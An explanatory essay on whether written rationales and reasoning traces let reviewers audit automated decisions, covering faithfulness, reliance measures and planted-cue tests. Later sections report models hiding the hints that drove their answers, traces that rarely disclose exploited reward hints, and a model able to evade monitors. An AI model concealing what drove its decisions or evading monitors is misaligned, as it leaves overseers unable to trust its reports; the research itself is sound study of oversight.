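# Whether written rationales let domain experts audit and override automated decisions

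## What written rationales are and what reviewing a decision involves

A written rationale is a text that accompanies an automated decision and gives reasons for it. Suppose a radiologist is reviewing a chest X-ray. The hospital's software has diagnosed pneumonia and given its reasons in a short paragraph: a hazy patch in the lower right lung, a blurred outline of the diaphragm, and a fever in the referral note. The radiologist must either accept the diagnosis or override it by replacing it with another. She can see the image, the diagnosis and the paragraph, but not the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). This is usually called black-box access.

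Loan officers, content moderators and benefits caseworkers can also have to review automated decisions that come with written rationales. Organisations that use these systems often say that human reviewers guard against wrong decisions and that rationales make this practical, since few reviewers have time to redo every case from scratch. That hope is reasonable, but it combines several expectations that depend on different facts.

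### Kinds of rationale

How useful a rationale is to a reviewer depends largely on how the system produces it. With a *post-hoc rationale*, the decision comes first, and then the same model or another one writes the justification. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one design in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote and then supplies one for each of the model's decisions. A reader who sees only the decision and the text cannot tell whether any of the listed reasons played a part. A diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, would have been the same whatever the rationale said.

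A *reasoning trace*, by contrast, is text that the model generates before its answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) presents a tool for reading traces that run from dozens of steps to more than a hundred, often double back on earlier decisions, and can contain factual and logical errors. Given enough time, a reader who has the whole trace can check each step. She still cannot see whether the answer depended on those steps, because the trace is itself output and she has no access to the activations that produced it.

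Many readers get only a summary of a model's reasoning. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues listed DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that show the raw trace, but two of the largest developers do not. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the newer models return no summary by default. Some Claude models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also withholds the raw text and returns a summary only to developers who ask for one. In OpenAI's sample response to a question about the capital of France, the summary includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence without any. Readers of such a summary cannot tell what the summarising model left out.

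*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, distinguishes between the internal reasoning, the provider's summary of it, and the written assessment in the output. A single response can involve all three, but the reader sees only the summary and the assessment.

An *automated judge* is a language model that grades or classifies other text, often with a reason for its verdict. It might mark a draft radiology report as incomplete and give the reason that the draft omits the size of the heart. The human reviewer can check the draft for the heart size, but she cannot see whether the omission or something else about the draft produced the low grade. Depending on the developer's instructions, the judge may write its reason before the verdict, as a trace, or after it, as a post-hoc rationale.

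Other rationales are feature scores put into words. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues explain in *Explainability in Practice* (2025) that methods such as LIME and SHAP attribute a single prediction to individual features of the input. A template or a language model can then turn the largest scores into a sentence, for instance that the patient's age and white-cell count raised the risk most. Because the scores come from a procedure run on the model, they are tied to its behaviour in a way that free prose is not. They can still mislead. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of simple word-counting models, in which several words in a discharge letter that together point to a disease code share the weight, so a less important word that shares its weight with no others can outrank them. A sentence built from those weights would put the less important word first and would not show the reader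 how the other words worked together.

The radiologist cannot tell from the paragraph which of these she has, because any of them could have produced the same three findings in the same words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rationale reflects what drove the decision. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it convinces a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

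Suppose the pneumonia model has learned from its training images that films from portable scanners mostly come from very ill patients, and this led it to diagnose pneumonia. Its written rationale still lists the hazy patch, the diaphragm and the fever, though none of them drove the diagnosis. The radiologist finds the explanation convincing because she would have given the same reasons herself, but it is unfaithful even if the diagnosis is right.

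Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, however carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When people rate rationales, they are rating plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves out some of the process behind the decision and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

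Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes, and the answers will depend on those readers' knowledge and biases. Measuring faithfulness requires indirect tests on the model itself, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes its evaluation as an open problem. The same paper says that the way language models are trained favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Correctness is a separate question, since a model can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

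### Checking one case and auditing a system

The radiologist is doing *case review*, which means checking one decision in order to accept or override it. For this purpose, she can use the rationale to decide where to look. It mentions a hazy patch in the lower right lung, so she checks there. If the lung is clear, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, whether or not the supposed patch affected the model's answer.

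The hospital may instead want to know whether the model misses more disease in women than in men, or whether it relies on the type of scanner. That requires a *system audit*, a check on how the system decides across many cases. Rationales are poor evidence for this unless they are faithful, because each one may list plausible clinical findings while the bias shows up only in the pattern of decisions. An auditor with black-box access can work without rationales, by comparing error rates between groups of patients or by submitting the same film with the scanner's label removed to see whether the diagnosis changes.

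Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example in which an explanation is useful for case review but worthless for an audit. A system classifies texts and highlights the supposedly important words. It highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer. Yet the highlights do not reflect how the system decides, so better performance by users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case of all if the explanation is unfaithful.

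Three claims therefore need separate tests: that a rationale helps a reviewer check a single decision, that it reveals how the system decides, and that reviewers who read rationales overrule the decisions they should and leave the others alone. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. A rationale might direct the radiologist to the exact spot where the model went wrong, and she might still accept the diagnosis at the end of a long shift.

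### Measuring what reviewers do

*Overreliance* is accepting a system's decision when it is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis. They class overreliance as behaviour, separate from trust. For example, a radiologist may distrust the software but still accept its answer because many more scans are waiting. *Automation bias*, the tendency to defer to automated advice and discount evidence against it, is one of several explanations researchers offer for overreliance. The opposite error, rejecting a correct decision, is called *underreliance*.

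A count of accepted errors leaves out whether the system changed anyone's mind. If the radiologist would have called pneumonia on her own, and the software wrongly does so too, her acceptance counts as overreliance although the software did not talk her out of a correct answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get round this by having the reviewer decide twice. She commits to an answer, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. They set aside the cases in which her first answer and the advice agree, because there nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or on herself. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

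- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the system right, the share in which she switched to the system's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the reviewer was first right and the system wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

A reviewer who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. One who accepted all advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

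Suppose a reviewer sees 100 X-rays, each with a yes-or-no diagnosis. In 20 of them, the system is right and the reviewer's first answer is wrong. In 10, the reviewer's first answer is right and the system is wrong. In the other 70 they agree, and the reviewer keeps that answer. The net change in correct diagnoses after advice is 20 × (relative AI reliance) − 10 × (1 − relative self-reliance). The table compares two reviewers with a third who accepts every answer the system gives.

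| Relative AI reliance / relative self-reliance | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net change | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 60% | 14 | 4 | +10 | 12 (6 right, 6 wrong) |
| 90% / 30% | 18 | 7 | +11 | 5 (3 right, 2 wrong) |
| 100% / 0% (accepts everything) | 20 | 10 | +10 | 0 |

Net accuracy is only one point higher in the second row than in the first, +11 against +10, but harmful reversals, in which the reviewer gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, rise from 4 to 7. The reviewer in the third row exercises no judgement at all, yet ends up exactly as accurate as the reviewer in the first row, who kept 6 of her 10 correct answers when the advice was wrong. The two would therefore be indistinguishable in a study that reported only final accuracy.

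Which of the first two reviewers a hospital should prefer depends on how serious each kind of error is. If all errors are equally serious, the 90/30 reviewer is better by one point. If an introduced error counts for more than one and a third times as much as a corrected one, the 70/60 reviewer is better. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate when the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. In this example the system alone is 10 points better than the reviewer alone, so the 90/30 reviewer meets the definition, but the 70/60 reviewer only matches the system and does not. It seems odd to call the 90/30 reviewer's reliance appropriate when she gave up 7 of her 10 correct answers, which is a good reason to report both ratios along with any overall score.

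*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in various ways. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, and about 10 used the two relative ratios. Lay people or crowd workers made the decisions in 20 of the 22, so the results may not hold for radiologists.

Both ratios also require a record of the reviewer's answer before seeing the system's decision. If the reviewer sees the decision from the start, there is no such answer, and an organisation can count only how often its reviewers override. That count is hard to interpret on its own because it doesn't show how many overrides were right. In the table, one reviewer was right in 6 of 12 overrides, and the other in 3 of 5.

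## When a written reason can expose a wrong decision

### Checking an argument on its merits

Suppose a caseworker is reviewing an automated refusal of housing support. According to the rationale, the applicant earned £2,300 in March and the limit for a single adult is £2,000. The caseworker checks the March payslip and finds that £600 of the total was back pay. She knows the scheme's rules exclude back pay, so she can override the refusal without understanding how the model computed its answer.

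The best argument for written rationales is that they can expose a wrong decision. Whether an argument holds up does not depend on who made it or why, so an expert can check a rationale's premises against the file and its inferences against what her profession knows, just as she would with a junior colleague's memo. It hardly matters here whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons. Even if the model refused the claim because of the applicant's postcode, the payslip still shows back pay and the refusal is still wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can use it to verify the answer. People, too, often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards, and a colleague can still check those reasons.

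*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that models that write plausible rationales deserve credit for supplying possible reasons. This is compatible with the caseworker example, because she needed only a possible reason she could test.

The argument has two weak points. One is that a decision can be right even when its rationale rests on a false premise. The applicant might be over the limit for some other reason, such as undeclared rent from a lodger. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason. A reviewer may then reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work out the case from scratch and saves no time.

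A rationale can also mislead by omission. In an example from Fok and Weld, software classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlighted premises will find them true and can miss the error, because whoever writes a rationale also chooses which premises the reader sees.

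*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what it would take to remove that advantage. It borrows from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Here the prover is a language model, and the verifier is a person with limited time who can't see the model's internals. One failed check is enough to reject a claim, but a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however cleverly the model answers.

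The running example is a conference schedule that a model has labelled free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement (no speaker in two places at once, no double-booked room) and draws one at random to check against the records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, each draw finds a failure with probability at least 1/*J*, so a bad schedule passes *n* draws with probability at most (1 − 1/*J*)ⁿ. With 50 requirements and a 5% ceiling on the chance of accepting a bad schedule, the organiser needs 149 passed checks, about three times as many as checking every requirement once.

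Random checks save effort only when each has a good chance of catching an error. One example is Freivalds' test of a matrix product, which Zhang and colleagues also use. Each check multiplies the matrices by a random vector. A wrong product passes a check at most half the time, so its chance of passing five is at most about 3%, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes. If she carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, that bound rises to about 5%, and a correct product is guaranteed only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five. Longer reviews therefore catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

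An ordinary rationale does not meet the condition that Zhang and colleagues set. The radiologist who looks for the hazy patch, the blurred diaphragm and the fever is running checks that the software picked. If she finds all three, she cannot tell how often a wrong diagnosis would have passed the same test. She does better if she adds a check of her own, such as looking for an enlarged heart, which would suggest fluid from heart failure instead. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments that suggest this problem is real. In them, a human adviser argued for one answer before a less informed judge, and many of the judge's errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

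### Cheaper to check than to work out

A rationale that can be checked is still of little use if checking it takes as long as doing the job. Fok and Weld base their theory on this point, claiming that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that on most tasks no explanation lets a person do so quickly.

Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a route through a large maze, for example, takes a long search, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall. A bad route does not prove that no good one exists, though. A single route is also not enough to check every kind of answer. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the reader would need the shortest route to each.

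When answers are easy to check, even an inaccurate system can help. Fok and Weld imagine a system that classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept those answers, classify the remaining images herself and reach 82% accuracy, while someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

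Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 they did not. In three they did, but they also did so without the explanation. The remaining five successes are the only results in which Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. The match between verification and success is striking, although they classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the published results. Their table also favors written rationales more than their conclusion suggests. Only seven of the 29 results involved rationales in words, but these include four of the five successes. Two of those four used interactive rationales.

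Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the drawbacks of simply accepting the AI's answer, so overreliance is a choice that responds to incentives. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow. It should make no difference when the task is easy, or when reading the explanation is as much work as the task. Higher rewards for a correct answer should also reduce overreliance.

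Researchers asked 731 online workers to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as accurate as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall. The highlighting made no detectable difference on mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but on mazes of 50 × 50 it reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did no better than the bare suggestion at any size. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it hit a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

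These results support the account, but only under favorable conditions. Every wrong answer came with a visible error that anyone who traced the route would find. A wrong diagnosis may come with a rationale that contains no error. The participants were lay people doing a low-stakes puzzle, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know how far the findings extend to medicine or law. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos observes that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

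The two theories often predict the same result for different reasons. Both explain experiments in which highlighted words failed to help people judge whether a film review was positive. Fok and Weld would say that the highlights cannot show whether the review is positive, and Vasconcelos and colleagues would say that reading the review yourself is just as quick. The theories differ on the effect of motivation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit theory, a radiologist who faces serious consequences for a missed error should check more carefully, and one with forty scans still to read should check less, even if the rationale is easy to verify. Fok and Weld's theory implies that checking more carefully will not help if the rationale cannot show whether the answer is right.

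Both theories imply that a written rationale is most useful in the housing case, where the answer depends on rules and documents, and the rationale directs the caseworker to one payslip in a file that may run to a hundred pages. They imply that it is of little use to a loan officer reviewing a prediction that an applicant will default. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, only one of whom repays, so no rationale written at the time of the decision could have told them apart. The radiologist's case falls in between. She can quickly confirm that there is a patch in the lower right lung, but deciding whether it is pneumonia is most of the original task.

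### What a convincing rationale is worth

A rationale that cannot prove an answer may still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing rationale for 90% of its right answers. The strength of a convincing rationale as evidence then depends on how often the system also writes one for a wrong answer.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. A reviewer finds the written reasons convincing for 720 of the right ones. If the reasons for 75% of the wrong ones (150) also convince her, the chance that a decision with a convincing reason is right is 720 ÷ 870, or about 83%, up from 80% before she read anything. If the reasons for only 40% of the wrong ones (80) convince her, the chance is 720 ÷ 800, or 90%.

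Her doubts need to be assessed in the same way. The last column of the table shows what happens to accuracy if she overrides every decision whose rationale doesn't convince her. It assumes yes-or-no decisions, so overriding a wrong answer always produces a right one.

| Wrong answers with a convincing rationale | Chance the decision is right if she is convinced | Chance it is right if she is not | Accuracy if she overrides whenever unconvinced |
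|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| 75% | 83% | 62% | 77% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| 10% | 97% | 31% | 90% |

In the 75% row, an unconvincing rationale is evidence of an error, but the decision behind it is still more likely right than wrong. A reviewer who overrode every decision with an unconvincing rationale would correct 50 errors and introduce 80. Overriding these decisions reduces errors only if fewer than 60% of this system's wrong answers come with a convincing rationale. Above that level, she should respond to an unconvincing rationale by examining the case herself.

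The figure in the first column has to be measured, because a reviewer cannot work it out from a single rationale. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring it in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition-level maths problems, some with the model's justification and some without, and asked whether each answer was correct. The students judged 83.6% correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. With 152 judgements in each condition, the gap is only four judgements, so it is more sensible to conclude that the justifications did not help than that they did harm.

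Zhu and colleagues then compared more systems, using language models as readers. More accurate models tended to score worse on the measure of how well justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly because of lower scores on wrong answers. Preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the preferred of two answers, had a similar effect in one small model, Tulu 3.1. When readers had accepted a wrong arithmetic answer without seeing a justification, the justification led them to catch the error 72% of the time before this training and 60% after it. Such training raises accuracy but makes the remaining errors harder to spot, which moves the system up a row in the table.

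How easily a reader can catch an error also depends on the type of question. Zhu and colleagues made errors in maths easier to catch by comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem and flagging the inconsistencies. This did not work reliably for factual questions, where readers improved only after an outside fact-checker (in the experiment, a stronger model) had marked the false claims. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that check other models' answers, finding that logical and mathematical problems are easier to verify than factual recall. Fok and Weld count some factual questions as easy to verify, but only when the explanation is a passage from a source the reader trusts. For example, the claim that Einstein was born in Ulm is easy to check when an encyclopaedia entry accompanies it. A rationale written for a professional should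 therefore cite the page of the file it relies on.

Even a strong signal may add nothing to what a particular reviewer already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes three measures: the most that any reader could gain from an explanation, the part of that gain that the human's own judgement does not already capture, and the change in decisions when people actually see the explanation. The percentages in the table are for an ideal reader, and a radiologist who had already noticed the hazy patch would gain less from a paragraph that mentions it.

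### Facts the system does not have

The reviewer can catch the system making a mistake with the information it has, but she may also overrule it because she has information it lacks. Economists call this private information, and *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) formally models a decision-maker who responds both to the algorithm's recommendation and to facts the algorithm never observes.

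Suppose the software estimates an 80% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 4 to 1. The radiologist remembers an X-ray taken two years ago at another hospital that showed the same patch in the same place, which suggests an old scar. Say such an X-ray is eight times as likely if the patient does not have pneumonia as if he does, and that it is independent of the other evidence. The odds fall to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of pneumonia, and she should override the software. But if the software had the old X-ray, its 80% estimate already takes the scar into account. Adjusting again would count the same evidence twice, and she would wrongly override the diagnosis.

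To use what she knows, she needs to find out what the system considered more than why it reached its conclusion. A list of the documents and data that went into the system would tell her whether the old film was included, which a polished paragraph about the diaphragm doesn't. The hospital can compile that list from its own records without relying on the model to describe itself. However, the model may not have used everything on the list.

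*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies an algorithm that selects the features of a case that matter most for the decision and shows them, without a prediction, to a person who has time to consider only a few. According to the paper, one advantage is that she can combine these features with her private information, whereas a prediction alone would give her a number to accept or reject.

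It is less clear that people use such help well. According to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), decision-makers often do not understand what information a model has. In an online experiment, prompts about relevant facts the model lacked changed how people combined those facts with its output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effect also varied with people's expertise. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable.

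Some reviewers will follow a recommendation even when they have reason to think it is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) describes a judge whose own information suggests that a defendant is low-risk, while the algorithm recommends jail. If she releases him and he reoffends, she will have gone against the official advice, so she may follow the recommendation to protect herself. A better rationale would not remove her fear of blame. The paper proposes that the algorithm withhold its recommendation when it is least certain, so that the judge has no official advice to go against in those cases.

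### Whether reviewers need to see inside the model

Some researchers think that outputs, including rationales, are too weak a basis for oversight. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. They compare it with white-box access, which lets auditors inspect the weights and activations and train the system further, and with "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and records of how developers built and deployed the system.

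They argue mainly that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule out failures. They also warn that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs to pass them. They note that black-box explanation methods often misidentify which inputs caused a decision, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful, a finding that the next section examines.

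Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that may slant its answers to suit its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals. If she also has access to the activations, she can test whether they contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, she has stronger evidence that the model will not slant its answers that way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

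Defenders of written rationales can accept nearly all of this, because it concerns claims about a system, not about individual decisions. Fok and Weld explicitly limit their theory to individual decisions and leave auditing aside. The radiologist wants to know whether this patient has pneumonia. The evidence is in the patient's chest, and even full access to the model's weights would not show her the old film from the other hospital.

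*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that queries have the advantage of showing how the system actually behaves. It leaves open which situations require more access.

Case review still depends on facts about the system. The radiologist cannot know how much weight to give a convincing rationale unless somebody has measured how often wrong diagnoses come with one. A hospital can do that with black-box access. It could show radiologists the software's rationales for several hundred past films with confirmed diagnoses, and count how many of the rationales for wrong diagnoses convinced them. Casper and colleagues' objection applies after this measurement, because the estimate holds only for cases like those in the sample. If the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the model, the old figure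 may no longer be right, and radiologists may not be able to tell from the new rationales.

A correct override can also leave the cause of an error in place. The caseworker restored the housing support because of the back pay. She never learned that the applicant's postcode had triggered the refusal, so she has no reason to reopen the neighbours' files. An auditor could find the problem by resubmitting the application with a different postcode, if she thought to try it.

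## Tests of whether rationales state what drove the model

### Changing one detail

Resubmitting the housing application with a different postcode would test the system, and changing one detail can test a rationale in the same way. Suppose a bank's model assesses two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Both applicants earn £31,000, have spent two years in their current job, owe £6,000 and missed one card payment last spring. The model approves the man and refuses the woman, and its rationale for the refusal cites her short time in the job and the missed payment.

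A loan officer who checks those two reasons will find that both are true. But they are equally true of the man, so they cannot explain why the model treated the woman differently.

The tester changes or adds a detail in the input (a *cue*) and sees whether the decision changes. If it does, the tester checks whether the rationale mentions the cue. A rationale that leaves out a cue that changed the decision is unfaithful, or at least incomplete. If the decision stays the same, the test has shown no influence for the rationale to report.

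Running each file once is not enough, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the model approves the man's file 80% of the time and the woman's 30% of the time. A single run of each would favour the man in 56% of attempts, show no difference in 38% and favour the woman in 6%. An unbiased model that approves both files 80% of the time would still give them different decisions in 32% of attempts.

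In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In one case, they asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained a small random-number function. The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers needed only black-box access to find that the names had misled the model.

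### How often models disclose a planted cue

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an influential early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

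Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two models that had been trained to reason at length before answering, whereas the earlier models did so only because the prompt told them to. The researchers planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the study also found that traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a long trace is no sign that the model has disclosed the hint. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

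Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the model openly relied on the hint in its reasoning trace. The models did so in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was not consistently higher for larger models.

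The rates also depended on the kind of hint and on what counted as disclosure. The middle column below gives the judge's verdicts. The right-hand column comes from a looser method, which counted any trace that matched a list of telltale phrases as disclosure and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint in the question | Disclosed, strict judge | Disclosed, looser method |
|---|---|---|
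| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows why the definition of disclosure matters. In a trace, the model might note that a professor favours C, say that it will work the problem out independently, and then reach C by a strained argument. The looser method counts that as disclosure, but the strict judge may not. A reader would learn from the trace that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, but not that it had decided the answer.

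Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's 39% for nominally the same model. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The figures therefore do not show that traces became more candid between 2025 and 2026, and rankings within one study are more informative than rates compared across studies.

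Evidence on the newest proprietary models is thinner. OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models in the model card, according to The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from its trace. OpenAI also said that Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding came largely from tests in which researchers instructed it to do so. The company found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside innocuous text, and its overall evaluations suggested that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results do not measure how often Astra's traces disclose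 an ordinary cue, but they are evidence against assuming that traces become more revealing as models improve.

### What reaches the reader

Some developers withhold the raw trace, so the person reviewing a decision may never see a cue that appears in it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the trace with the final answer in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models followed a hint. Words associated with the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The extreme case was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces contained such words 93% of the time and whose answers never did.

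That 55.4% probably overstates how much the models left out of their explanations. The prompt asked them only to select one of four options, so an answer with no reasons counted as an omission. Traces are also far longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain words on the list, some of which, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are common in any discussion of an exam question. Even so, the differences between models are hard to attribute to the word list alone. Qwen3.5-27B, given the same questions and hints, mentioned the hint in its trace but not its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

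Test results for raw traces do not apply to a summary or a short justification in the final answer, so a hospital or bank that relies on written rationales should ask the supplier which text its reviewers will see.

### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that planted-cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since every explanation leaves something out. They found that many of the traces that failed the planted-cue test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Letting models generate more text also raised the share of cases in which they mentioned the cue, to as much as 90% in some settings. A cue could also change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

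In the loan example, the applicant's sex could lead the model to describe two years in a job as "short", where it would have written "steady" for a man, and that word could then change the decision. The trace would show this step in the reasoning but not that the applicant's sex caused it.

Barez and colleagues cite this objection and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Their definition of faithfulness is not especially strict. A trace has to identify the factors that mattered and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but it does not have to report every internal computation.

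How much the dispute matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled looking up the rough size of the answer in a table, but when asked, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a badly incomplete account of what the model did, but a reader can still use it to check that the answer is 95. The loan officer, however, may want to know whether the bank's model discriminates, and she cannot learn that from a rationale that leaves out the applicant's sex, whether it counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete.

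Many researchers nevertheless treat traces as evidence of how a system works. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025, and it labeled 217 as relying on traces in this way to support their method or a safety claim. The share was higher among the medical papers (14 of 35), but that sample is small.

### Models that follow a known rule

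A planted cue reveals only one influence on the decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models to follow rules that the researchers had generated. Each rule was a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no checks on one to four of the ten fields in a file. The files concerned buying a car, choosing a film, or deciding whether an AI system would violate a safety policy.

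The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2, a small language model with two billion parameters, each to make decisions by its own rule. A third learned to add a faithful rationale after each decision, naming the fields the rule used. Another third learned to cite a decoy rule that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned only to decide.

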